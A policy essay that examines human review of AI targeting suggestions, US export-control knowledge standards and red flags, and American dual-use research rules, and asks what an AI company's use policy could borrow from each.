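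The adjusted probabilities from the West Point study give a rough idea of what review might achieve. Suppose software suggests 1,000 targets and 50 of them are wrong. Reviewers would approve about four of the 50 if they accepted wrong suggestions as often as the cadets did, and about nine if they accepted them as often as the public did. Given the study's statistical uncertainty, the ranges are roughly two to six for the cadets and eight to eleven for the public.

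On these numbers, human review would stop more than 80% of the mistakes, which is a strong reason to require it. But the true number of approved mistakes could be a lot higher, because the probabilities cover only people who switched from their own answer to the AI's wrong one. A reviewer who independently made the same mistake as the software would also approve the target.

The calculation also treats the 50 mistakes as unrelated. If they all came from the same outdated database, an average of four might not describe any individual reviewer. One who checked each target against that database might approve all 50, while one with recent images might catch nearly all of them.

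Good software can make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a systematic review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the software was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. In the illustration, reviewers would see 19 good suggestions for every bad one, so they might gradually stop looking for the bad ones. But real reviewers have more than ten seconds and far more at stake than survey participants, which should make them more careful.

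### When people were the problem

In 2003, failures in the American Patriot missile's tracking and identification systems contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn describe both machine and human failures, including an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Human operators were present, but the organisation had taught them to leave most of the work to the system.

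In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgment. A human decision came between the analysis and the attack, and it made the outcome worse.

A policy that gives the human the final say would not have helped the passengers on that flight. An alternative is to require both the person and the software to agree before an attack goes ahead. For planned strikes on buildings, the main drawback would be some delay. It would be riskier for air defence, because a ship could be hit by a real incoming missile while waiting for both to agree.

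Senior commanders can also weaken a review before it begins. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports that officers had only seconds to check names from Lavender were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had accepted. If they are right, giving each officer more time would have changed little, because officers would still have applied the same threshold.

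An army's procedures may require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who follows such a procedure isn't showing automation bias, and much of the responsibility shifts to the people who wrote it. The supplier doesn't automatically become responsible, but if it knows about the procedure, it can no longer cite the officer's independent judgment as a safeguard.

### What makes a review real

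A drafter could start by requiring that reviewers have enough time for each case. A limit on how many cases one person may approve in a shift is probably better than a minimum number of minutes per case, which a reviewer can easily evade by leaving a file open while doing something else. The limit should be lower for cases that need outside checks, such as a strike near homes or a loan application with disputed debts.

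Reviewers also need evidence that the software did not produce. A loan officer needs the original bank statements as well as the model's summary. A military analyst might need a new satellite image or a public map. The model's own explanation is not enough, since it may repeat the mistake it is supposed to reveal. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that the most effective designs get users to verify outputs independently. The same research shows that explanations that are simplistic or mentally demanding can increase misplaced trust.

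Adding a second reviewer helps only if that person has different evidence. Two reviewers who each approved 8.3% of wrong suggestions would both approve less than 1% of them if their mistakes were unrelated. If both looked at the same seven-year-old photograph, the second review might add almost nothing.

Where the work allows it, reviewers should record their own judgment before they see the model's, as the participants in these experiments did. This uses up much of the time the software was supposed to save, so a customer could limit it to a random sample of cases. For example, a lender could hide the credit score from its officers for some applications.

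Anthropic already requires that reviewers have the authority to change a recommendation, but they must also be able to use it in practice. Someone who can approve a target with one click but must write a page to refuse it will be tempted to approve. A manager also shouldn't be able to send a refused case to other reviewers until one of them agrees. If each reviewer had an 8.3% chance of approving a wrong suggestion, the chance that at least one of three would approve it would be about 23%.

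Finally, the customer should record how often reviewers refuse. If tests show that 5% of a system's suggestions are wrong, but reviewers refuse only 0.5% of all suggestions, they must be approving at least 90% of the wrong ones. A refusal rate of 5% would look better, but it wouldn't show that the refused suggestions were the wrong ones.

A customer can test whether its reviewers catch the AI's errors by planting suggestions it knows to be wrong. Airport security services do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to test their screeners. Reviewers who catch 20 out of 20 planted errors could still be missing nearly 14% of such errors in general, at the 95% confidence level. If they catch 60 out of 60, that upper limit falls to just under 5%. A bank can run this test fairly safely with invented applicants, but an army should run it only in exercises, or behind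 a block that prevents anyone from ordering a strike on a planted target.

### The American and Chinese statements on human control

Recent diplomatic statements are much less specific. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be "involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".

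China's official account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, 2026), does not mention this agreement and contains nothing specific about military uses of AI. In it, Xi says that the two countries should prevent the security risks of AI and ensure that it is "always under human control".

Bessent's wording is vague, even if both governments accept it. He did not explain what makes a military action "major", so it is unclear whether an attack on one building would qualify. Being "involved" could mean investigating a target for a week or approving a hundred at once. Neither government's statement mentions analysis, target nomination or ranking. An army could have software find, rank and propose every target and still claim to follow Bessent's version, as long as a person gave the order.

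An earlier agreement was narrower but clearer. Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reported a White House statement that both leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That decision is a definite event, so it is clear which choice a human has to make. But the statement, as Reuters quoted it, set no conditions for the analysis behind that choice. A president who decided on the basis of a false warning of incoming missiles would still be in control in the sense the two leaders affirmed.

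## What export controls classify instead: items, end uses and end users

An American who studies satellite photographs for Russian military intelligence needs a licence from the U.S. government, even if a Russian officer chooses every target. American export controls depend on what someone supplies, what it is for and who receives it, and rarely on whether the person supplies analysis or action or whether a human has the final say.

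### Lists and catch-all rules

The State Department controls exports of weapons and military services, and keeps a munitions list. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls most other goods, software and technology, and has its own list, which defines items by technical features. An exporter checks whether a product matches a description on that list and, if it does, whether exporting it to the destination country requires a licence. Products that match nothing on the list fall into a residual category, EAR99, and companies can usually export them without a licence.

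The control list classifies items, and catch-all rules cover unlisted items according to their end use and end user. An office printer, for example, needs no licence for most foreign customers, but it needs one if the seller knows it will go to Russian military intelligence.

Some analytical software is on the munitions list itself. The State Department (2026) says that the list has covered certain "intelligence-analytics software" and still does. The department revised the wording in 2014 and later found that exporters might read the new wording as excluding this software. It was still extending a temporary correction in August 2026.

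### What counts as knowledge

Under the Commerce rules, a company knows something if it is certain or nearly certain of it, or is aware of a "high probability" that it is true or will happen. Investigators can infer this awareness when someone consciously disregards or wilfully avoids facts. According to Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University blog, the high-probability standard has applied since 1996. The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in 2004 to replace that phrase and add a "reasonable person" standard, but the blog quotes the definition with its old wording, so the bureau apparently didn't adopt the change.

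A high probability is more than a possibility. A firm that sells traffic forecasts to a road authority can imagine that an army might one day obtain them, but it doesn't know that one will.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, a company may generally rely on what a customer tells it unless there is a warning sign, or "red flag". If there is one, the company has to ask about the end use, the end user and the destination. Examples of red flags include a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, a customer who is reluctant to discuss what a product is for, and a freight company listed as the final destination.

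The company then reviews all the information, including the answers. If they explain the red flag, it may go ahead with the sale. If it still has reasons for concern, it must either drop the sale or submit the facts to the Bureau, usually by applying for a licence. It must not "self-blind", for instance by telling sales staff to discourage customers from mentioning the end use. What one employee knows can also count as the company's knowledge, so a salesperson can't protect the firm by keeping quiet.

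This requires less of a supplier than the European SCHUFA judgment does. SCHUFA needed to know how heavily each bank relied on its scores, whereas an exporter mainly has to pay attention to the information it receives and follow up anything strange. The drawback is that a buyer who lies carefully and places a plausible order will often go undetected.

### Software for recognising objects from above

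On 6 January 2020, Commerce imposed a control on software very close to the vehicle counter in the depot example. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) covered software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a kind of image-recognition model, to analyse geospatial images and point clouds (sets of data points in a coordinate system). The software had to do all four of these things:

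1. give the user a graphical interface for marking objects, such as vehicles or houses, to collect examples of what the network should and should not detect
2. adjust the positive examples for scale, colour and rotation, so that they vary less
3. train the network on the examples
4. use the trained network to find the objects in images, by matching their rotational patterns

The control applied to exports to every country except Canada, and the Bureau reviewed applications case by case. The only licence exception was for certain shipments by or to U.S. government agencies. A French road authority training a network to count lorries and a foreign army training one to count tanks would have needed the same kind of licence.

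Commerce controlled software for building a detector, not the use of one. A company that trained the network at home and exported only the finished vehicle counter would have had a good argument that the entry did not cover the counter. So would a company that removed the graphical interface, since the entry covered only software that met all four criteria. The rule could also affect harmless products. *Export Control on Artificial Intelligence Software May Have Unintended Consequences*, from the optics society SPIE, advised companies making software for self-driving cars to check whether the rule affected them.

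The classification lasted one year, and Commerce could extend it twice if the United States asked other countries to adopt the same control. The United States put the proposal to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, but the group did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic and had too little time for the proposal in 2021. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) therefore extended the control for a third year. Any further extension would have required a senior official to publish a finding that it served national security or foreign policy.

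The control then appears to have lapsed. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, a copy of the regulation from June 2026, still lists the software, but gives 6 January 2023 as the date it becomes EAR99 and records no later amendment. The listing is little evidence that the control is still in force, because the table also includes an epoxy whose date passed in 2016.

Even without the listing, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the software is for Chinese military intelligence. A definition based on graphical interfaces and colour correction would probably have become outdated anyway, as general-purpose models became able to read images. The catch-all rule doesn't need rewriting each time the technology changes, although someone has to keep track of the agencies.

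### Helping military intelligence

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its catch-all rule, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, in January 2021. A company needs a licence to export anything covered by the Commerce rules if it knows that the product will serve, even partly, a military-intelligence end use or end user. The rule covers Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, along with countries that the United States embargoes or designates as supporting terrorism, such as Iran and North Korea. The Bureau reviews licence applications with a presumption of denial.

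"Military-intelligence end use" means developing, producing, operating, maintaining or repairing munitions items that support a military-intelligence organisation. Although the term sounds as if it covers analysing intelligence, summarising intercepted messages on an ordinary laptop would probably not qualify.

The other half of the rule, which covers the laptop, applies to military-intelligence end users. These include any intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed services or national guard, and the rule names several, such as Russia's GRU. If the customer is one of these, its task doesn't matter. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* covers civilian intelligence agencies, but is generally limited to items on a shorter list.

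A companion rule on services bars "U.S. persons", broadly American companies, citizens and residents, from supporting these organisations without a licence. *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, on eCFR, the online edition of the regulation, defines support to include any contract, service or job that the person knows "may assist or benefit" these organisations. That would include translation, image analysis and maintenance.

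Under the same regulation's separate rules on advanced chips, someone who carries out a decision to approve a shipment, for example by preparing financial documents, doesn't need a licence to do so. This resembles Anthropic's exemption for carrying out a decision that a person has already made. Commerce did not extend its exemption to help for military intelligence, so an American bookkeeper at the GRU could not rely on it.

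### The proposals of July 2024

In July 2024 Commerce and State proposed much broader controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) would have dropped the word "military" and covered every government intelligence or reconnaissance organisation in 45 countries, including American partners such as Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

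It would also have covered private companies and other bodies that perform intelligence functions for such an organisation. The Bureau's list of these functions included planning, surveilling, "analyzing and producing", and disseminating. A contractor that only wrote summaries for a foreign spy agency would therefore have counted as an intelligence end user itself. American companies would have needed a licence even to provide such customers with ordinary business IT services, although the proposal excluded purely administrative services, routine freight and work with published information or fundamental research.

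American law already required a licence for "defense services", and the State Department proposed extending the term to certain assistance with foreign intelligence activities. Covington's *U.S. Departments of Commerce and State Issue Proposed Rules* (2024) notes that this assistance would not have needed any connection to a weapon or other item on the munitions list. Teaching a foreign agency to find patterns in phone records could then have required a licence. The title of ArentFox Schiff's article, *Does the Proposed New ITAR Definition of 'Defense Services' Catch More Than it Releases*, suggests that industry lawyers were concerned about the definition's breadth.

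The Commerce proposal had not become law by mid-August 2026, when the regulation still used the narrower military-intelligence wording and the shorter list of countries. The State Department had received at least 27 comments on its version and still planned a final rule in September 2025, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). A company drafting a use policy can borrow the wording of either proposal but shouldn't present it as law.

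### Training a model for someone else's spies

In May 2025 Commerce applied the existing catch-all rules to AI training. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) concerns models for parties with headquarters in Macau or in countries under American arms embargoes, including China. If a company knows that such a model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, three activities may require a licence:

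- supplying advanced chips to anyone, such as a foreign data centre, who will use them to train the model
- changing the end use or end user of chips that a data centre already has, so that they train the model
- providing support or any other service for the training, if the provider is a U.S. person

Training comes well before any operational task. Even if the finished model only sorted intercepted emails, the statement would still apply because of who wanted them sorted.

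The second activity is downstream repurposing in legal terms. Commerce treats a change of end use within a country as a transfer, so a data centre can need a licence even if no chip leaves the building. The statement applies this rule to chips, which are countable and stay where someone puts them. The rule would be much harder to apply to a vehicle count that one official emails to another.

Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* says that the statement also puts cloud providers on notice that Chinese customers may be training such models, which may in some cases allow the Bureau to attribute knowledge to a provider. The statement did not amend the regulations. In August 2026 the rule on support by U.S. persons still contained no separate provision on AI training, so providers had to work out their duties from the general ban.

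### A mapping agency that shares a building

Suppose an American firm sells online access to software that finds roads, buildings and vehicles in satellite images. A mapping agency in a country covered by the military-intelligence rule wants to use the software for its land register. The firm learns that the agency shares a building with the armed forces' intelligence directorate.

The shared building doesn't prove anything, since governments put unrelated offices together to save rent. But it looks like a red flag, and the Bureau says its list of red flags is incomplete. The closest item on the list concerns chip factories. If a bridge or tunnel connects an ordinary plant to an advanced one, the supplier must treat them as a single facility unless the Bureau advises otherwise. That rule doesn't apply to government offices, so the mapping agency and the directorate remain separate customers,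 but the firm still has to find out whether they are separate in practice.

| Question | Reassuring answer | Answer that should stop the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the agency report to? | The land ministry | The general staff, for which it does reconnaissance |
| Who can log in, and where do results go? | Named surveyors, on the agency's own servers | A shared server that the directorate can read |
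| Which places will it examine? | Farmland and towns in its own country | Airfields across the border |
| Does it do any work for the directorate? | No, and the ministry confirms this | Yes, from time to time |

The last answer is enough to stop the sale, even though most of the images will show farmland, because the ban on services covers work that the firm knows may benefit the directorate. The firm should also stop if the agency refuses to answer, since reluctance to discuss the end use is a red flag. The firm could apply for a licence instead, but it should expect a refusal.

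If the answers are reassuring and fit everything else the firm has seen, it may go ahead without sending an inspector to the building. But if a support engineer notices the directorate's staff logging in three months later, the engineer's knowledge can count as the firm's, and the firm would have to suspend the service while it investigates.

The result depends heavily on the country. If the agency were Egyptian, the current military-intelligence rule would not apply to its neighbours, although the 2024 proposal would have covered them. The proposal would also have covered the mapping agency itself if it processed images on the directorate's behalf.

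None of these questions is about whether finding vehicles is analysis. The firm needs to know a fair amount about its customer to answer them, but it can sell the same software to a road authority without asking any of them.

### Did policymakers overlook intelligence and targeting?

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that AI policy focused on the wrong military danger. Policymakers worried that foundation models would help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, armies were already using AI for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR), and mistakes there were killing civilians.

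The paper says that this focus led to poorly chosen rules. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required companies to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Almost no model at the time exceeded these thresholds. A small model that an army has tuned to find vehicles can do that job better than a huge general one, yet would fall far below the thresholds. Khlaaf and her co-authors also doubt that keeping a model's weights (its learned parameters) secret would help much, because attackers can extract training data and parameters by querying the model.

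They would pay more attention to data. In their view, AI systems run on familiar hardware and software, but what they have learned sets them apart. Commercial models learn from large amounts of personal information, which a military also needs to find and track people. They therefore recommend treating personal information in training data as a security risk, extending limits on the sale of such data to the models trained on it, and possibly keeping military AI separate from commercial models. They also want armies to be able to trace the data and labour behind any model they use.

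Their main point has held up well. Within two years the U.S. military was using Claude inside Maven during a war, and no compute threshold could have distinguished that use from summarising reports for an insurer. They were also right to count intelligence work as a dangerous use, rather than as a harmless step that comes before one.

The charge of neglect applies more to AI policy than to export law. Before the paper appeared, the Commerce Department already controlled geospatial training software and help for military intelligence, and the State Department listed intelligence software on its munitions list. But these rules targeted foreign rivals, so they did little to protect civilians whom the United States or its partners might attack.

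The argument about personal data is weaker. Finding a fuel truck requires no personal information. Lavender did depend on it, but Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that Lavender is not a foundation model. An army with its own surveillance records would still have them if every AI company removed personal information from its training data. Removing it might do more to protect people from stalkers than from armies, and it would also make commercial models worse at many ordinary jobs.

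The potential death toll from weapons of mass destruction is also a good reason to have rules about pathogens, but it doesn't justify leaving out targeting. An engineered pandemic could kill far more people than any targeting system has, so it may deserve most of the attention even if it is unlikely.

In *The GPT Dilemma*, written at OpenAI, Hickey (2024) finds it difficult at every stage for one state to tell whether another is using foundation models for civilian or military purposes. A model for customer support can be repurposed for intelligence analysis, and the computers that simulate the climate can also simulate a war. Of the three main inputs (data, algorithms and computing power), Hickey still considers computing power the most promising for telling the uses apart.

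Both could be right, because computing power may be the easiest input to monitor and still be a poor predictor of what a model will do. Data is a better predictor, but a government can hardly inspect every dataset. Export law avoids part of this problem by basing controls on the customer, who can be identified by name and address.

### What a use policy could borrow

An AI company could copy the knowledge standard almost word for word. Anthropic can already act on suspicion alone, but under the export standard a company would first question the customer about a suspicious request. It would cut the customer off if the answers left a high probability of a forbidden use, and it would not have to prove what the customer intended.

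The policy would have to define what counts as an AI company's knowledge. Its software may flag a conversation that no employee reads. If such a flag doesn't count, the company can stay ignorant by hiring too few reviewers, a form of self-blinding. A sensible rule would give the company a fixed time to review serious flags, then treat it as knowing what the flagged conversations contain.

End-user checks would also transfer fairly well. A company can't investigate millions of accounts, but it could question customers that raise red flags and require integrators to do the same. It could also send integrators notices about particular risks, as Commerce did with cloud providers, so that integrators could not later claim they were unaware of those risks.

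The knowledge standard may achieve very little on a classified network. Self-blinding means cutting off information that would normally reach the company, and almost none reaches it from such a network. A duty to follow up on information would mean little unless the company had a contractual right to receive it.

Export law is also no model for deciding how a company's own government may use its products. Its lists of forbidden users contain foreign organisations, and it makes exceptions for American agencies and their contractors. The military-intelligence rule would stop an American company from counting vehicles for the GRU, but it wasn't meant to stop the company from ranking targets for Central Command. An end-use rule for AI companies would have to cover friendly customers too.

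Export controls work partly because of advantages that only governments have. The Commerce Department can consult the Defense and State Departments before it grants a licence, while an AI company mostly has to rely on the customer's answers and public records. OpenAI's approval process for national security work resembles licensing, but OpenAI earns money from the customers it approves.

Governments also have investigators and criminal penalties. An exporter that conceals important facts in a licence application breaks the law, whereas a customer that lies to an AI company mainly risks losing its account and perhaps being sued. Commerce can put a foreign organisation on its Entity List without showing that the organisation broke a rule. The listing restricts what the organisation can obtain from any American supplier, while a customer banned by one AI company can try another.

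## How dual-use research rules treat knowledge that others can misuse

Dual-use research is legitimate scientific work whose results someone could also use to do harm. A virologist who finds out how a flu virus could become able to spread between mammals may help others recognise a dangerous strain early, but may also help someone make one. Publishing the finding causes no infection unless someone else acts on it, so a policy that considers analysis safe for that reason would have to consider publication very safe too.

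American rules on dual-use research mostly reject this reasoning. They classify an experiment by its likely results and require a review before it starts. The newest version, however, places almost no requirements on purely computational work, which restores a distinction between analysis and action.

### Two papers on bird flu

In September 2011, Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam announced that his group had made an H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. A second group, led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka, had done similar work.

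An American biosecurity advisory board first wanted the most sensitive details left out of both papers because they might help someone turn H5N1 into a weapon. It changed its mind in March 2012, according to the blog post *Flu researcher Ron Fouchier loses legal fight Over H5N1* (2017). Kawaoka's paper appeared in *Nature* in early May.

Fouchier's paper took longer because the Dutch government treated sending the manuscript to the American journal *Science* as an export that needed a licence. According to slides published by UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office, the government thought the licence was the only instrument it had. Scudellari reported in *H5N1 Researcher to Defy Dutch Gov't?* that Fouchier was at first prepared to defy the government, but he later applied under protest. Sending the manuscript without a licence could have led to up to six years in prison, according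 to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He received the licence on 27 April 2012.

Erasmus went to court over whether scientists need an export licence to publish H5N1 research like Fouchier's. In September 2013, judges in Haarlem sided with the government, reasoning that publishing without a licence would have broken European rules on the spread of biological weapons (DutchNews, *Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit*, 2013). Under that ruling, similar H5N1 studies in the Netherlands would also have needed a licence. But an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled it in mid-2015, reasoning that the lower court should never have taken the case because Fouchier had applied for a licence and received one. The appeal court therefore left open whether a scientist needs permission to publish.

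The dispute only partly supports the claim that publishing is not acting. Neither the American board nor the Dutch government treated the papers as harmless just because any harm would depend on someone else misusing them. The Dutch ministry wanted a licence because the research "could be used for the wrong purposes", according to a summary by KFF, an American health policy organisation. Both treated the risk of misuse as a reason to check the findings, but eventually allowed publication.

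Both also checked very late, after the virus existed and Fouchier had announced the main result. By then, officials could only let the paper be printed in full, have details removed or block it. Removing the details would also have kept them from laboratories that watch for dangerous strains.

The Dutch requirement covered applied research but not fundamental research, a distinction with much the same weakness as the one between analysis and action. Fouchier could accurately say he was learning how flu adapts to mammals, and an official could just as accurately say he had produced a virus that spreads through the air.

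### From listed agents to listed outcomes

The U.S. government issued its first general policy on dual-use research on 29 March 2012, in the middle of this dispute. It made federal agencies review the work they paid for. A 2014 policy added reviews by the universities and other institutions that did the work. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014) explains which projects the two policies covered:

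- **Activity:** the project directly used one of 15 listed agents or toxins, in a form that had not been weakened.
- **Expected result:** it was likely to have one of seven kinds of effect, such as making the agent spread more easily.
- **Later use:** someone could directly misapply the resulting knowledge or products to pose a serious threat.

A project had to meet the first two conditions to be reviewed, and also the third to count as "dual use research of concern". None of these conditions required anyone to decide whether an experiment was analysis.

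The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) kept this structure but covered nine outcomes and many more pathogens. It also created a stricter category for pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Before approving a project in that category, reviewers had to find that no safer method could answer the same question equally well.

Under the 2024 policy, an outcome counted as expected if experts thought it had a "non-trivial likelihood". They could ignore outcomes that were technically possible but highly unlikely. A "non-trivial likelihood" is a lower threshold than the "high probability" in export law. A one-in-ten chance of creating a more contagious virus would surely be non-trivial, but few people would call it a high probability.

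The 2024 policy was set to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federally funded research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function" work, which makes a biological agent more dangerous in certain ways. The order also called for a new policy.

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), drops the list of agents and keeps seven outcomes, much like those of 2012. It bars federal funding for research that seeks or achieves one of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of doing so, if the research could also have "significant negative societal consequences". Research that only might have such an outcome can receive funding after an outside review. The policy also includes an end-user rule, which bans funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern",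 or by listed institutions and people abroad, whatever the experiment.

| Policy | Activity | Expected result | Later use or harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 and 2014 | Work with 15 listed agents | Seven effects | Direct misuse that poses a serious threat |
| 2024, general category | Work with a much longer list of agents | Nine outcomes | Misuse that needs little or no modification |
| 2024, pandemic category | Work with any potential pandemic pathogen | Four outcomes | A serious threat to public health or security |
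| 2026 | Work with any biological agent | Seven outcomes | Serious harm to society, with or without misuse |

The last column shows a useful change: the older policies had reviewers consider how a malicious person might use a finding, and the 2026 policy also covers accidents, such as a virus escaping from a laboratory. An AI company has the same reason to look beyond misuse. The strike on the school in Minab killed children even though nobody had misused the school's old label.

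The 2026 policy is in force as of December 2026, but much of the guidance and procedure for applying it may still be missing. One passage gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline is either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, uses the shorter period. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said that projects already flagged would stay paused until NIH's own requirements were ready. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for its researchers, still treated that guidance as pending. The 2025 suspension is therefore still the most important rule for a scientist with a flagged project.

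### Designing something on a computer

While preparing the 2014 policy, the government asked whether it should cover computational experiments with the listed agents. Two comments supported the idea, but the government left these experiments out. The 2024 policy encouraged but did not require institutions to oversee computer models that could directly enable the design of a pandemic pathogen.

The White House's 2026 policy on high-risk life sciences research is more explicit. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even when that research designs new biological agents, unless a listed foreign entity or a country of concern is involved. Otherwise, the restrictions begin when a proposal plans to make or modify the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will convene a group to monitor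 AI in biology instead of banning funding for it.

The U.S. government has therefore drawn a line between analysis and action in one of the most dangerous fields of research. An exemption for design is easier to defend when somebody examines the next step, and making an organism from a design requires a laboratory and materials, which other people can check. From July 2027, for instance, researchers with NIH funding must buy synthetic genetic material from suppliers that follow a national screening policy. But the designer could send the file to a person who has no federal funding and does not have to follow these rules.

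A safety tool may need little change to become dangerous. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes an exercise at a small American company. The company used a model to predict whether a molecule would be toxic, so that its software could avoid harmful drug candidates. The researchers reversed that objective, and in under six hours the software proposed about 40,000 molecules that it scored as likely to be highly toxic. The researchers did not make any of the molecules.

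The company turned a predictive task into a design task by changing what the software searched for, while keeping the same staff and much the same tools. A supplier that had approved the project as "toxicity prediction" would have had no reason to review it again, and if it had asked about the expected result, the truthful answer would have been safer medicines. Initial approval gives little protection in such a case unless a change of objective triggers a new review.

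The American policies would not have covered the exercise, because they concern biological agents and toxins and this was computational chemistry. A list of candidates is also far from a weapon, since some of the predictions were probably wrong and someone would still have had to make the substances. AI companies that ban all work on chemical weapons do not need to decide how close such a list is to a weapon, but they do need to notice when a project has turned to that kind of work.

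### Who reviews the work, and when

Under the 2026 policy, the lead scientist must state in writing whether a proposal might have one of the seven outcomes. If it might, a committee with at least five qualified members at the scientist's institution helps weigh the risks and benefits. If an agency is considering funding the project, the scientist and the committee also write a plan for keeping it within the rules. A single government-wide review body then makes a recommendation, within 90 days if possible.

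The duty continues after funding begins. The committee checks each approved project at least once a year. If the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist must stop immediately and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours.

The scientific committee sees the plan first, while the method is still easy to change. It also knows what the project was supposed to find, so it can recognise an unexpected result. Under most AI policies, by contrast, a human reviewer such as a loan officer or targeting officer sees a finished output and has to decide whether to trust it.

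The 2024 policy applied the same idea to routine analysis. Collecting samples and sequencing viruses for disease surveillance normally fell outside its pandemic category, unless someone modified the virus to make it more dangerous. But researchers had to watch for unexpected results that might need review. Anthropic's exemption for internal analysis has no such requirement. A bank's summarising tool stays exempt even if the bank discovers that its officers refuse nearly everyone whose summary mentions a missed payment.

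### Old lists, self-review and delay

Lists of agents go out of date, and a new or engineered pathogen may not be on any of them. In 2013, one commenter suggested reviewing all research that could have one of the seven effects, whatever the agent. The government kept the list in its 2014 policy because many institutions had never done such reviews and needed a well-defined task. Twelve years later, it adopted something close to the commenter's idea.

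The change has made the rules harder to predict. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, said the 2026 policy could in practice be either too loose or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. About half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The 2024 policy had expressly left the tuberculosis bacterium off its general list. Although a list can miss new dangers, scientists can use it to confirm that a project is acceptable.

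*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), from ASPR, the federal health preparedness agency, defends the new policy as a single clear standard that replaces several complex and subjective ones. The policy does set a single standard, but its clarity depends largely on how agencies interpret "substantial risk" and "significant negative societal consequences", which makes the missing guidance very important.

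Self-review is an older problem. The scientist who wants the grant judges the research first, and then colleagues at the same university, which also wants the grant, judge it. The government replied in 2014 that institutions know their own research best, which is true but doesn't remove the conflict of interest. The 2026 policy deals with it better. Committee members may not have conflicts of interest, the final recommendation comes from outside the institution, and the government's review body may audit up to a quarter of all statements that a project raises no concern. An institution can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years over a false statement.

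Delay is the hardest criticism to answer. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology said the new policy would impede the country's ability to respond to outbreaks. The government replies that the policy does not prohibit developing essential medical products, and that urgent projects can get a review within 30 days. But those promises do little for the paused projects, some of which have now waited about a year and a half, far longer than an ordinary 90-day review. Some of the suspended work concerned antibodies and had no direct connection to making a pathogen more dangerous.

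### What could suit a company with millions of requests

An AI company cannot have a committee review every request. Suppose it receives a million requests in a day and its software flags 1% of them. Reviewing the 10,000 flagged requests at ten minutes each would take about 1,700 hours, or a day's work for more than 200 people. Most reviewers would also see one question without knowing what came before it.

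The company could instead review projects. A bank that wants to process loan applications, or an integrator that sells software to armies, can describe its plan in advance. The company would ask what the project should produce, who will receive it and what could go wrong. It would approve the project once, rather than judging each summary or forecast separately. Ordinary users with a chat account have no project to register, so the company would still have to rely mostly on automated checks for them.

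A short list of outcomes would help reviewers more than a list of tasks. It might include a new entry on a target list, a record of a particular person's movements and a refused loan. The "non-trivial likelihood" threshold seems right for a few hundred registered projects, but it would flag far too much if applied to every request, because almost any map or list of names could conceivably help someone do harm.

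The rule on unexpected findings may be the most valuable part. A road authority might register its traffic forecast, and a month later an engineer might notice that the forecast reveals when army convoys leave the depot beside the road. Although nobody planned this and the task is still forecasting traffic, the authority would have to stop publishing results for that stretch of road, tell the AI company within a day and wait for a new review. It could keep retiming its traffic lights everywhere else. The same duty would apply if the objective changed, as it did in the drug-discovery exercise.

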